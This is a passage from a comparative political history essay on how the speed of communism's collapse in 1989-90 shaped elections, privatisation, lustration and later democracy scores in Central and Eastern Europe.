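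The Front did give up one advantage. The first draft of the election law had single-member districts, which would probably have given it nearly every seat, but the final law was proportional. The change may have had two causes. NDI and NRIIA report that the Liberals got the credit for it, and *Mapping Eastern Europe* mentions another interpretation, that the Front feared a victory too large to be believed.

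The Front would probably still have won if the election had been held in September instead of May 1990, but by less. By the next election, in September 1992, it had split in two. Iliescu's half won 28 percent of the vote, and he needed a second round to stay president. The opposition did not beat him until 1996. The Front's margin in 1990 mattered because the parliament elected that May also wrote the constitution.

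The Front may also have been less improvised than it appeared. In August 1990 two of its former leaders, Silviu Brucan and General Nicolae Militaru, told a newspaper that a plot against Ceaușescu had begun in the 1970s and had won over most of the army by 1989. The Front had always denied existing before the revolution. If Brucan and Militaru were telling the truth, the people who took over in December had more time to prepare than anyone else in Romania.

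### Bulgaria's communists choose their moment

Todor Zhivkov had ruled Bulgaria for 35 years when his Communist Party colleagues, who had concluded that the party had to reform to survive, forced him out on 10 November 1989. Refworld's *The Bulgarian Socialist Party* calls this a palace revolution. The opposition, a collection of small groups with little national organisation, united as the Union of Democratic Forces on 7 December.

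Round table talks followed in January. BTA's *Communist Party, Anti-Communist Opposition Start Roundtable Talks* lists the main decisions, which ended the party's leading role, took the army, police and courts out of party politics, and dissolved the department of political police. Formally, the opposition got much of what it wanted, but the party kept control of the government and in April renamed itself the Bulgarian Socialist Party.

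The opposition knew it needed time. Early in 1990 the CIA reported that the opposition would ask the government to postpone the election until November and to give it equal access to the media and a building for its headquarters. The vote went ahead in two rounds, on 10 and 17 June. Three days before the first round, more than half a million people attended an opposition rally in Sofia, according to BTA's *Half a Million Rally in Sofia in Hope for Democratic Change*. The Socialists nevertheless won 211 of the 400 seats and the Union 144. Surf Wiki's *1990 Bulgarian Constitutional Assembly election* gives their shares of the vote as 47 and 36 percent.

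IFES, an American organisation that observed the election, found the count accurate. The Socialists did best in the countryside and among manual workers, and the Union did best among young people and urban intellectuals. IFES heard most of the complaints about intimidation in places where the opposition had few poll watchers and had hardly campaigned. In six months the opposition had been able to draw large crowds in Sofia, but it had not had time to reach the villages. It knew this, and it refused to join a coalition and put its hopes in local elections that might break the power of the village party bosses, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgaria's Democratic Opposition Rejects Calls for Coalition* reported after the vote.

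Winning early helped the Socialists less than they must have expected. They could not write a new constitution alone, because it needed two thirds of the assembly, or 267 votes. They also had to govern through a severe economic crisis, which, according to Human Rights Watch, all but paralysed them. Their government fell in November 1990, and the Union won the October 1991 election with 34 percent to the Socialists' 33. The Union's share was slightly smaller than in 1990, despite sixteen more months to organise, while the Socialists' share had fallen by 14 points. The Socialists therefore lost much more because of their record in office than because of any improvement in their opponents.

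### The same week in June

Czechoslovakia voted on 8 and 9 June, the two days before the first round of Bulgaria's election. Civic Forum was only eighteen days older than the Union of Democratic Forces. In both countries, a new alliance led by dissidents had about six months to prepare for an election against a communist party with members in every town.

| | Romania | Bulgaria | Czechoslovakia |
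|---|---|---|---|
| Old leader falls | 22 December 1989 | 10 November 1989 | 24 November 1989 |
| Main opposition forms | January 1990 | 7 December 1989 | 19 November 1989 |
| In government before the election | the Front | the communists | coalition with a communist minority from 10 December |
| Founding election | 20 May 1990 | 10 and 17 June 1990 | 8–9 June 1990 |
| Opposition's time to organise | about 4 months | 6 months | 6½ months |
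| Vote for the old rulers or the group that replaced them from within | 66% | 47% | 14% |
| Vote for the strongest opposition force of 1989–90 | 7% | 36% | 47% |

Control of the government better explains the difference between Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia than the two extra weeks, which were too short to account for it. By the end of December 1989 the Czechoslovak communists had lost the presidency and most of the cabinet, and were about to lose a large part of parliament. They still had their members and offices, but they could no longer use the ministries or broadcasting to their advantage. Civic Forum campaigned as the party of the president. In East Germany, too, the former ruling party kept the best organisation in the country but won only 16 percent of the vote.

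According to NDI and NRIIA, about one in six Romanian citizens belonged to the communist party, the highest share in the region. Yet the party disappeared as an electoral force almost at once. The Front had taken over the state in December, and it won without claiming any connection to the party.

The parties' reputations also mattered. *Mapping Eastern Europe* notes that many Bulgarians did not regard communism as a foreign imposition. Russia had helped to free the country from Ottoman rule, no Soviet troops were stationed there after the war, and under communism a poor farming country had become an industrial one. Czechs had lived in an industrial democracy before the war and under Soviet occupation since 1968. The Bulgarian party could also present itself as the party that had removed Zhivkov, whereas the Czechoslovak leaders resigned only when crowds forced them to. A later election would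 not have saved the Czechoslovak communists, and an earlier one might have hurt them more.

### Companies inside state companies

Slow change gave insiders an opportunity in business rather than in government. Poland and Hungary had begun economic reforms before their regimes fell. These reforms were supposed to make state firms more efficient, but they also gave managers legal ways to take property out of those firms.

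Hungary went furthest. From 1985, most state firms had councils of managers and employees that chose the director and made the main business decisions, so in practice the ministries lost control. A company law that took effect in January 1989 let state firms set up limited companies, and another law that summer let a whole firm convert itself into one. Typically, a state factory founded a new company and gave it the best machines and buildings, often at a low valuation, in return for shares. The managers or a friendly investor bought the rest of the shares cheaply. The profitable contracts moved to the new company, while the debts stayed with the factory, which still belonged to the state.

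Hungarians called the transfer of state property to new companies "spontaneous privatisation". The number of limited companies in Hungary grew from 450 at the end of 1988 to about 4,500 a year later. That growth is only an upper limit on the practice, because many of the new companies were honest businesses with no state property. No reliable figure exists for how much property changed hands this way. The agency that was supposed to supervise such deals opened only in March 1990, weeks before the founding election.

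In Poland, a law of December 1988 let anyone start almost any kind of business. On 24 February 1989, during the round table talks, parliament passed another law that made it easier for state firms to put their property into companies. Polish managers had less freedom than Hungarian ones because workers' councils watched them. They therefore often set up a private company alongside the state firm. The state firm sold its goods to this company at a low official price, and the company resold them for whatever customers would pay. The company might also rent equipment from the state firm for very little.

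The best-known Polish estimate comes from an official check of about 1,600 such companies around 1990. Their shareholders included about 700 directors and other senior managers of state firms and about 80 party officials. Poland then had more than 8,000 state firms, so the practice was widespread but far from universal. Managers outnumbered party officials by almost nine to one, as one would expect, since party officials did not run factories they could buy from.

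The timing only partly supports the claim that delay favours insiders. The main laws came before the talks, so the long negotiations did not create the opportunity for insiders, but they left it open because the economic committees at the Hungarian talks decided nothing. Bulgaria's communists also adopted a basic company law in January 1989, ten months before Zhivkov fell, but according to *Mapping Eastern Europe* they never really put it into practice. Czechoslovakia's reforms were even more limited, and when the regime collapsed, managers had almost no legal way to turn state property into their own.

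### An agency and a booklet

East Germany and Czechoslovakia therefore had to invent privatisation after the collapse, and they did it very differently.

The East German agency, the Treuhandanstalt, began as an attempt to keep insiders out. In February 1990 Wolfgang Ullmann of Democracy Now proposed to the Round Table that a trust hold the state's firms for the citizens, who would receive shares. Modrow's government created the agency on 1 March but left out the shares. Six days later the old parliament passed a law on the sale of state-owned buildings, which let many people, including officials, buy houses and the land under them at very low prices just before the election.

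In June the new parliament told the Treuhandanstalt to sell the firms, about 8,000 of them with some four million employees. Most could not compete once their costs were in West German marks, and the agency wanted buyers with money and experience. It usually negotiated each sale, weighing the price against the buyer's promises to invest and keep jobs. By the time it closed at the end of 1994, it had sold or shut down nearly all the firms and lost more than 250 billion marks. Only about 1.5 million of the jobs were left. By the usual estimate, West Germans bought about 85 percent of the property and East Germans about 5 percent. East Germans, including the managers, gained little.

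Czechoslovakia had no rich partner to sell to, and its citizens had few savings. Václav Klaus, the finance minister, wanted to privatise quickly, before managers could start taking over firms as they had in Hungary. Under the voucher scheme, any adult could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about a week's wages and exchange the points for shares. Officials set each firm's share price in points. If people asked for no more shares than were available, they got them at that price. If they asked for far more, nobody got any, and officials raised the price for the next round. The first wave had five rounds in 1992, and about 8.5 million people took part, more than half the population.

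The scheme was fast and open to everyone, but its designers gave little thought to what would happen afterwards. Most people knew nothing about the firms on offer and handed their booklets to investment funds, some of which promised to pay back ten times the booklet's price within a year. The funds collected about 70 percent of the points. Several of the largest belonged to banks in which the state still had big stakes, and those banks also lent to the firms their funds owned. With ownership spread so widely and hardly any supervision, the people in charge of some firms and funds moved the assets into their own companies, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling". The country did not have a securities regulator until 1998.

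The Czech nomenklatura appears to have done about as well after a collapse of twelve days as the Polish one did after seven months of bargaining. The sociologist Iván Szelényi and colleagues traced people who had held nomenklatura posts in 1988. Five years later, about half of those in both Poland and the Czech Republic still had some position of authority, often as managers, as did about 43 percent in Hungary. These figures don't measure wealth, and 1993 was too early to catch most of the tunnelling. Managers knew how to run the firms and whom to call, which helped them in every country that did not bring in replacements from outside.

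Slovakia is an example of the same pattern within a single state. It shared the fast collapse and the first wave of voucher privatization with the Czech lands. In 1995, under no pressure to move quickly, Mečiar's government cancelled the second wave and sold firms directly, often to its own supporters and at low prices.

### Who opened the files

Insiders' success in business also affected how countries dealt with the communist past. In 1991, Elster expected demands for punishment almost everywhere in the region, and thought they would grow if former communists became the new economic elite.

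Delay helped the old regime by giving its secret police time to destroy their files. These files mattered because by the end communist rule depended more on informers than on open terror. In Poland, a communist general remained interior minister until July 1990, and his secret police went on destroying files into that year. In East Germany, citizens saw smoke and suspected that officers of the secret police, the Stasi, were burning papers. They began occupying Stasi offices on 4 December 1989, and most of the files survived. The Czechoslovak secret police had only a few weeks, but still destroyed a good deal in early December.

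| | Law | Time since the party lost its monopoly | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | October 1991 | under 2 years | barred secret-police officers and informers, and party officials from district level up, from senior state posts for five years |
| Germany | November 1991 | 2 years | let people read their own Stasi files, and let public employers check their staff |
| Hungary | March 1994 | 4½ years | had judges check high officials, who could resign quietly or see their past published |
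| Poland | April 1997 | 7½ years | made about 20,000 officials and candidates declare any secret work for the security services |

The Czechoslovak law was the harshest. It applied to appointed posts in government, the army, the courts, state broadcasting and state firms, but not to elected ones. It relied on the secret police's own registers, which listed some people only as possible recruits. The constitutional court struck out that category in 1992. Szczerbiak's *Explaining patterns of lustration and communist security service file access* (2014) reports that archivists had long used the word "lustration" for checking a name against a register, and that politicians picked it up from officials during the struggle for control of the Czechoslovak files.

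Poland took the opposite course. In August 1989 Mazowiecki spoke of drawing a "thick line" between past and present. He meant that his government was not responsible for the economic damage it had inherited, but people came to use the phrase for his leniency towards the communists. In May 1992 the Sejm ordered the interior minister to name senior officials who had worked with the secret police, and gave him 21 days to do it but no guidelines. He produced a list of 66 names taken from the archives, which was leaked at once. It included President Wałęsa, the speaker of the Sejm and the leader of a strongly anti-communist party, the last two of whom had supported lustration. The Sejm dismissed the government the next day.

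A law finally passed in 1997, after an outgoing interior minister accused the prime minister of spying for Russia and the prime minister resigned. Military prosecutors later dropped the charge. Under the law, officials who admitted to having been informers could stay in office, while those who lied about it lost their posts and could not hold public office for ten years. The special court needed 21 judges, but only 11 were willing to serve, so the checks did not begin until 1999.

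Delay did not make the question easier. In 2005 a journalist posted online a list of 240,000 names from the archive that mixed informers with their victims. Two years later parliament extended the duty to make a declaration to as many as 700,000 people, including teachers and journalists, but the constitutional court then struck down much of the law. Szczerbiak traces part of the pressure to corruption scandals, which many Poles blamed on networks of former secret policemen in business. These events bore out the prediction Elster had made about a dozen years earlier.

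### Skeletons in the opposition's closet

The communists in Poland and Hungary had given up power expecting lenient treatment, but nobody could enforce a promise of leniency once they had lost office. In *Captured Commitments*, the political scientist Monika Nalepa (2010) argues that the opposition kept the promise, and waited to open the secret police files, out of self-interest. The secret police had recruited informers among the dissidents, so opening the files would expose members of the opposition too. Nalepa calls such secrets "skeletons in the closet".

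Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opposition party would gain 2 points from a law that exposed only former communists, but would lose 4 if the law exposed its own leaders instead. If *p* is the chance that its leaders include informers, the law is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 2 − 6*p*, so the party should open the files only if *p* is less than one third. Its leaders do not know *p*, but the communists do, or at least know far more about it, and they have a reason to make the opposition think it is high. A cautious opposition may therefore leave the files closed even if it has very few informers.

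Nalepa's *Skeletons in the closet* (2010) uses the same idea to explain why lustration came later. New parties appeared whose leaders were confident they had no informers in their ranks, so these parties had nothing to lose from lustration. Former communists who expected to lose an election also had a reason to pass a mild law first, because it made the next parliament less likely to pass a severe one.

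Some opposition figures certainly had something to hide. István Csurka, a founder of the Hungarian Democratic Forum, admitted in 1993 that he had signed an agreement to inform. The Polish list of 1992 included several heroes of the opposition, though being on it did not prove that someone had collaborated. But Szczerbiak finds little direct evidence for Nalepa's claim that fear of exposure guided anyone's decisions. Her main support for it is 13 anonymous interviews, which she does not quote. One of the former communists she interviewed even said that the opposition's negotiators at the round table were the people the secret police had failed to break. Two of the politicians on the 1992 list had also called for lustration themselves, which is hard to explain if they were weighing the risk as Nalepa suggests.

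Her account of the Polish law of 1997 is even weaker. The former communists proposed a mild version in 1996, when the right was divided and no election was near. In April 1997, only months before an election, they voted against the final law. Two opposition parties and the former communists' junior coalition partner passed it.

East Germany's opposition was also full of informers, but Germany opened the files anyway. Just before the election of March 1990, the leader of Democratic Awakening resigned over his work for the Stasi, and the leader of the Social Democrats had to step down soon afterwards for the same reason. Nalepa's argument is about negotiated transitions, and no one in East Germany had promised the Stasi anything, so this case does not refute it. But it does suggest that silence also depended on who held the files and who voted on them. The German files were already out of the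 Stasi's hands, and most of the members of parliament who voted to open them were West Germans.

Poland's silence in the first year or so has a simpler explanation. Communists ran the army and the police until July 1990, and Jaruzelski was president until December. Nalepa's explanation is more useful after that, especially for Hungary, where the former communists won only 11 percent of the vote in 1990 and could not have stopped a law by themselves.

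Szczerbiak also discusses a theory that the speed of the collapse made the difference. Rigid regimes fell suddenly and left their officials with no credit for the change, while Polish and Hungarian communists earned some legitimacy for helping to bring it about. This theory fits the four main cases but not Slovakia, which inherited the Czechoslovak law and let it expire, while the Czechs renewed it. It also does not explain why Romania, where the regime fell in a week, had no rules on its files until 1999.

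### What each speed put off

The negotiated transitions put off decisions about property and the past because the regime's negotiators had too much to lose, not because time was short. Even Hungary's long talks left both questions unsettled. A government elected later could take them up, but by then managers held some of the property and security officers had burned some of the files. These losses were permanent, whereas a bad election law could be changed.

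In Czechoslovakia and East Germany, the Communists were too weak to demand silence about the past, and within about two years both countries had decided how to deal with secret police collaborators and state property. These decisions were hasty. Czechoslovakia trusted the secret police's registers and started a stock market without a regulator, and the Treuhandanstalt sold off East Germany's state-owned firms in four and a half years. Both countries put off a new constitution, which the Czechs and Slovaks never agreed on and the East Germans left to a united Germany.

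Romania and Bulgaria moved as fast as Czechoslovakia but delayed the same reforms as Poland and Hungary. Both had new constitutions by the end of 1991, but most large state firms stayed in state hands until the middle of the decade or later, under managers the old regime had appointed. Bulgaria passed its first lustration rules in 1992, only after the Socialists had lost an election. In both countries, the job of opening the files and investigating the managers would at first have fallen to the managers' former colleagues.

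## Does speed predict the quality of a settlement across countries?

The speed at which the old regimes fell can't be the main reason the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary now differ in how democratic they are. The Czech Republic and Slovakia had the same twelve-day revolution, the same founding election and the same deadlocked federal parliament, but by one widely used measure the Czech Republic was the eleventh most democratic country in the world in 2025 and Slovakia was fiftieth. Hungary, whose communists took four months to negotiate their way out of power, came ninety-fourth.

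### The rankings side by side

The measure is the Liberal Democracy Index of the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that combines ratings by country experts. The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and how well courts and parliaments restrain the government. The table sets the 2025 scores from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) beside the three clocks. It also includes Bulgaria and Romania because there are only four main cases.

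| | Preparation time | Collapse time | Time to founding election | Time to new constitution | Score, 2025 | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | almost 13 years | 12 days | 6 months | 3 years | 0.79 | 11 |
| Poland | about 12 years | 7 months | 25 months | 7½ years | 0.64 | 36 |
| Slovakia | almost 13 years | 12 days | 6 months | 2¾ years | 0.57 | 50 |
| Bulgaria | under 2 years | 9 weeks | 5 months | 1½ years | 0.50 | 67 |
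| Romania | none | 1 week | 5 months | 2 years | 0.46 | 69 |
| Hungary | under 2 years | 4 months | 5 months | 21½ years | 0.32 | 94 |
| Rank correlation with score | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | | |

Bulgaria's collapse time runs from Zhivkov's removal to mid-January 1990, when parliament deleted the Communist Party's leading role from the constitution. East Germany is missing because it no longer exists as a state. United Germany scores 0.78, but most of its people live in the west, so its score is a poor measure of the eastern settlement.

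The bottom row shows the rank correlation between each time and the countries' scores. It is 1 if ranking the countries from shortest to longest time also ranks them from lowest to highest score, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation is 0 for both collapse time and the time to a new constitution, although the latter would be 0.8 without Hungary.

The high correlation for preparation time could be due to chance. About one in twenty random orderings of the six countries would match the democracy ranking as closely, and the table makes four such comparisons. The preparation measure also counts Charter 77 for Slovakia, although few Slovaks signed it. Moving Slovakia down to the level of Hungary and Bulgaria still leaves the correlation at about 0.8, which is mildly reassuring. The correlation for the time to a founding election is equally high but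 less reliable. Every country except Poland voted within five to six and a half months, so the ranking depends largely on differences of a few weeks.

The result also depends on which year's scores are used. Hungary's score fell from 0.65 in 2010 to 0.32 by 2024, according to Hvylya's *Cato study maps how Hungary dropped to last place*. Using Hungary's 2010 score and leaving the other countries' scores unchanged would raise the correlation for collapse time from 0.0 to 0.4 and lower the correlation for preparation time to 0.6. The 2025 scores also predate the April 2026 election that removed Orbán.

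The order also depends on the index. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Its 2026 country pages give scores of 95 (*Czechia*), 88 (*Slovakia*), 82 (*Poland*) and 65 (*Hungary*). The V-Dem Institute puts Poland above Slovakia, but only by 0.07, and it attaches an uncertainty of about 0.06 to each of their scores, so the two indices may not really disagree. Both put the Czech Republic first and Hungary last among these four.

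### Too many causes for four countries

A comparison of four countries can't measure how much the speed of collapse affected the quality of the settlements, because the countries differed in too many other ways. The same history of repression helped make both the collapses fast and the oppositions weak. The four cases also weren't independent, since later oppositions learned from earlier ones. The comparison can still refute a sweeping claim, such as that a fast collapse always produces a bad democracy. It can also show how speed affected a particular settlement, if the dates and the negotiators' own accounts fit that explanation.

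Of the four countries, only Czechoslovakia was a federation of two nations. The communist world's other two multinational federations, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, also broke up, though their regimes took far longer to fall than Czechoslovakia's twelve days. Czechoslovakia's federal structure therefore seems to explain its breakup better than the speed of its revolution does. Only East Germany could join another existing state, West Germany, and that explains most of what was unusual about its settlement.

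Income is harder to separate from speed because the two fastest collapses happened in the two richest countries. Political scientists have long found that rich democracies rarely fail. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi put the risk of a breakdown at "practically zero" above $4,000 a person, in 1990 dollars. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) quote this estimate and note that more recent researchers doubt it still holds. Hungary was well above that level in 2010. Income might still help explain why the Czech Republic has done better than Romania, but it can't explain why Hungary has done worse than Bulgaria.

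The remaining rival explanation is the prospect of joining the European Union. East Germany joined the European Community on unification. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia's two successor states, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, joined the EU in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Candidates had to show they had stable democratic institutions. In 1997 the EU invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to start membership talks but declined to open them with Slovakia because of how Mečiar was governing. Mečiar's opponents took office after the 1998 election, and Slovakia caught up in time to join with its neighbours.

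In *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, the political scientist Michael McFaul (2002) thought the prospect of joining the EU and NATO could outweigh a bad start. He points to Bulgaria and Romania, where people from the old regime dominated the first years. Both became more democratic over the following decade as they sought membership. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had more promising starts but no such prospect, and they became less democratic. Armenia was also at war, which makes the comparison less reliable.

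The EU's pull weakens once a country has joined. The EU can withhold money from a member, but all the others must agree before it can suspend that member's voting rights, and for years the Polish and Hungarian governments protected each other. bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* reports that V-Dem now counts Hungary, Romania and Slovakia among the EU members moving towards autocracy. Bulgaria had one of the sharpest declines in 2025 among countries that Freedom House rates as free, according to Democracy Without Borders.

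All these countries had a similar prospect of membership, so that prospect can't explain much of the order in the table. It may have hidden the effects of their founding settlements for a while by rewarding every government for the same reforms. If so, the 2025 scores are a better test of the settlements than the 2004 scores would be. But by 2025 another two decades of politics had passed, and much of what the scores reflect has nothing to do with 1989.

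### Does it help to make a pact?

Most theories of democratic transitions are about the mode of transition, which overlaps with speed because bargaining usually takes longer than a collapse. The theories came from southern Europe and Latin America, where military and other right-wing dictatorships had given way in the 1970s and 1980s. Their central idea, as McFaul summarises it, is the pact, in which moderates on both sides agree to keep the most dangerous questions off the agenda, share out the gains and exclude the radicals. A pact is most likely when neither side can win by force. If the two sides also don't know who will win the first election, each has a reason to choose rules that protect the loser, as Hungary's negotiators did when they required two-thirds majorities for many laws.

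In 1991 the political scientists Terry Karl and Philippe Schmitter sorted transitions by who acts and by what means:

| | Mainly compromise | Mainly force |
|---|---|---|
| Elites lead | Pact | Imposition |
| Masses lead | Reform | Revolution |

In *Political Transition Processes in Central and Eastern Europe*, Welsh (1994) quotes scholars who called the mode of transition a "principal determinant of whether democracy will emerge". They expected pacts and impositions to work best, since the old rulers keep some control and have less reason to fight back. They also warned that Eastern Europe might turn out differently.

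Poland and Hungary came closest to pacts, but the main guarantees in Poland's agreement lasted only five months, and the Hungarian opposition refused to share power. East Germany and Czechoslovakia don't fit neatly into any category, because huge crowds drove out their rulers with little force. All four countries had free elections and peaceful changes of government in the 1990s, so the mode of transition made no difference to whether democracy emerged. In 2025 Poland and Hungary scored 0.64 and 0.32, while the successors of Czechoslovakia, where the regime had collapsed, scored 0.79 and 0.57.

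Gerardo Munck and Carol Leff refined the scheme in *Modes of Transition and Democratization* (1997). They asked whether the people driving change came from inside the regime, outside it or both, and whether they confronted the other side or accommodated it. They classed Poland as a transaction between the two sides, Hungary as an extrication, in which weakened rulers bargain for a way out, and Czechoslovakia as a rupture. They argued that the mode of transition matters because it shapes the first rules, the competition between elites and the willingness of the main players to accept the results.

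This more modest claim does better, since it can explain Poland's reserved seats as a concession to a regime that still had an army, and Hungary's free election as the best terms a weaker regime could get. It fits Czechoslovakia less well. A rupture should give the opposition the most freedom to write new rules, but Civic Forum kept the communist constitution, including a veto that nobody had designed for real politics. The claim doesn't account for whether the opposition has time to use the freedom it has won, or wants to break the law to do so.

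Helga Welsh put less weight on the mode of transition than on how people settled conflicts during it. In her account, people make decisions by command in a dictatorship, by bargaining during a transition, and by competition with some cooperation in an established democracy. Bargaining happened in every mode of transition, and Welsh's dates for the round tables show that how long it lasted had little to do with the speed of the collapse.

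| | Talks | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 22 January – 14 May 1990 | 112 days |
| Hungary | 13 June – 18 September 1989 | 97 days |
| East Germany | 7 December 1989 – 12 March 1990 | 95 days |
| Czechoslovakia | 26 November 1989 – 31 January 1990 | 66 days |
| Poland | 6 February – 5 April 1989 | 58 days |
| Romania | 27 January – 1 February 1990 | 5 days |

Poland, supposedly the slow case, had the shortest talks of the four main countries. East Germany's Central Round Table met 16 times, involved 276 members and advisers, and lasted nearly as long as Hungary's talks. Romania had only two sessions, in which the National Salvation Front could outvote everyone else, and Welsh doesn't consider them real bargaining.

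Her account fits Czechoslovakia well. By 1991 the broad movements of the revolution had split into competing parties, and politicians were fighting for votes before they had agreed on a constitution. It also fits Hungary, where competition began early but the two largest parties still made a pact to repair the two-thirds rules. It explains less about why the countries' outcomes differed so much, since all four bargained and Bulgaria bargained longest. The account is also hard to test, because anyone can say afterwards that a country that failed to agree began competing too soon.

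### The case for a clear winner

McFaul argued that after communism, democracy did best where democrats were strong enough to impose it. He thought the pact theorists were wrong to credit an even balance of power. They had mostly studied successful transitions, in which evenly matched sides compromised. The failed transitions show that evenly matched sides also often fight, because each believes it can win. Tajikistan had such a balance in 1991, and about 50,000 people died in the first year of its civil war.

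To test this, he sorted 28 post-communist states by the result of an early election, usually held between 1989 and 1992. He counted the balance of power as favouring the old regime if the communists or their direct successors won more than 60 percent, as favouring the challengers if their opponents did, and as even otherwise. He then compared these groups with Freedom House's ratings for 2000.

The challengers won clearly in twelve countries, and nine of those were democracies in 2000. Armenia, Bosnia and Georgia were the exceptions, and all three had fought wars over territory. Where the two sides were evenly matched, only Bulgaria and Mongolia had become democracies. Belarus and four Central Asian states, where the old regime had won clearly, were dictatorships. Romania started with a similar balance of power but became a democracy anyway, which McFaul attributes to the pull of the West.

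Poland had a pact, but speed helped the Poles get rid of this bad bargain before it became entrenched. McFaul argues that the pact survived only until the June election showed how strong Solidarity was. Its concessions then collapsed before anyone had time to get used to them. He suggests that a similar pact in 1981, with the Soviet Union still behind the communists, might have left much more lasting privileges.

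The Czechoslovak communists bargained with the leaders of the street protests. Welsh counts more than two months of talks, and the two sides formed a government together on 10 December. McFaul is right that the communists had little left to bargain with by then, but he goes too far when he writes that they never negotiated cooperatively with the protest leaders, and that the transitions in Czechoslovakia and East Germany had no element of a pact.

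The elections McFaul uses to measure power also came rather late. Hungary's negotiators wrote most of their rules in the summer of 1989, when nobody knew how the vote would go, and voters confirmed the opposition's strength only in March 1990. By then the transition had changed the balance of power. McFaul acknowledges the objection that this balance is part of what needs explaining. He replies that Poland's religion, location and neighbours were much the same a century earlier and didn't produce democracy then, so the balance at the decisive moment must have mattered in its own right. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain where Solidarity's strength came from, and preparation is an obvious possible source.

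In Czechoslovakia, Civic Forum and Public Against Violence had an overwhelming advantage over the communists, but it didn't help them in the dispute between Czechs and Slovaks. McFaul partly allows for this limit to his argument, since he holds that a country must agree on its borders before it can settle its rules. East Germany isn't among his 28 states and would have been hard to classify, because the party that won in March 1990 was a former ally of the communists.

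Hungary is the greatest difficulty for the theory. McFaul gives institutions little weight, arguing that if powerful democrats write the rules, their choice of electoral system hardly matters because their commitment will keep the country democratic. In 2002 Hungary looked like good evidence for this. But Fidesz, one of the democratic groups of 1989, used the 1989 rules to entrench itself after 2010. Commitment can fade, and a country then has to rely on its rules. McFaul also had election results to measure power but no comparable measure of belief, so there is a risk of judging who the real democrats were by what they did later.

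His study has one clear finding about speed, but it concerns economic reform. The post-communist countries that reformed their economies fastest were also the most successful democracies, although the pact theorists had thought it dangerous to change the economy and the political system together. Reform may have helped democracy, or strong democrats may have been able to carry out both changes.

### Organisation built beforehand

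The best evidence that preparation matters comes from *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018), in which the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar followed 112 new democracies in 80 countries over half a century to see how long each survived. The longer people had mobilised against the old regime, the more likely the new democracy was to last. This contradicted the older view that lasting democracies come from deals among elites, without mass participation.

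Kadivar used South Africa to work out why a long unarmed campaign can help the democracy that follows it. A movement that has to keep going for years, without weapons and against a hostile state, needs branches, meetings, money and people who can run things. When it wins, it can supply leaders for the new government and connect that government to ordinary people. Its organisations can also oppose the government if it starts to abuse its power.

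Poland fits this rather well. Solidarity's first election came nine years after its founding, and although it spent most of that time underground, it had enough people to fill a parliamentary list and a cabinet. Hungary also fits, since its small circles of intellectuals had no such movement behind them and its democracy later eroded badly. The Czech Republic doesn't fit. Charter 77 had existed for almost as long as Poland's opposition, but mass mobilisation there lasted only weeks, and the Czechs now have the highest score. Charter 77 did supply a president and a group of people who trusted each other, so a small organisation may provide some of the same benefits as a large one.

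Democratic survival is also a crude measure of a settlement's quality. Hungary's democracy would have counted as a success for its first twenty years, and a country can remain a democracy for decades under rules that make it hard to govern.

Dahl and colleagues give another reason for caution. They used data from 1900 to 2019 to study whether mass campaigns lead to democracy at all. The study included campaigns that had democratic aims and at least 1,000 participants. They counted a transition if a country's score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy rose above 0.4 during the campaign or in the two years after it.

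Dahl and colleagues model the chance that a non-democracy becomes a democracy in a particular year as f(θ*M* + β*x*). *M* is 1 if there is or recently was a campaign and 0 if not, *x* stands for things such as income, population and the age of the regime, and f turns the total into a probability. They let θ, the effect of a campaign, change over time, whereas earlier studies usually assumed it was the same in every year.

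The study found no clear effect of campaigns on the likelihood of a transition for most of the twentieth century. Campaigns began to make transitions more likely in the early 1980s, and the effect peaked just before 2000 and had disappeared by about 2014. The study also checked whether a few famous cases could explain this pattern. More than 20 successes from the peak period would have had to fail before the peak flattened noticeably, and about ten failures after 2010 would have had to succeed to remove most of the later decline.

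The revolutions of 1989 therefore happened during an unusually good period for protesters. Much of Kadivar's evidence comes from the same decades, so his finding may not apply equally well to other times. But Dahl and colleagues study whether a regime becomes democratic, while Kadivar studies how long democracy lasts afterwards. Protest may have become less likely to win, and long preparation may still help the movements that do.

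Neither study measures collapse time. McFaul comes closer. He found that transitions dominated by one side were usually quick and produced stable regimes, while evenly balanced ones took longer and ended badly. But the stalemate could easily have caused both the delay and the bad result. Some of the stable regimes were also dictatorships, so their stability was hardly a good outcome.

The best available test is to compare countries that had similar time to prepare but whose regimes collapsed at different speeds. Poland and Czechoslovakia had about the same number of years to prepare, but Poland's regime fell in seven months and Czechoslovakia's in twelve days. Poland's score of 0.64 lies between those of the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Hungary and Bulgaria both had under two years to prepare, and Hungary's collapse took about twice as long as Bulgaria's. Hungary now scores lower than Bulgaria,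 but in 2010 it scored higher than Bulgaria does today. Collapse time makes no consistent difference in either pair.

The regimes in Czechoslovakia and Romania both collapsed in under two weeks, but only Czechoslovakia had an organised opposition beforehand. The Czech Republic and Slovakia both score above Romania. They were also richer and had lived under democracy between the wars, so the comparison doesn't prove that the opposition made the difference. But it is consistent with Kadivar's much larger study and with events in Bucharest in December 1989, when there was nobody outside the old elite to take over.

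### Months spent drafting

People had more control over how long they spent writing a constitution than over how fast the old regime collapsed, so a link between drafting time and results would be more useful. There is little evidence of one, and the drafting times that Ginsburg and colleagues collected don't firmly establish that slowly written constitutions lasted longer.

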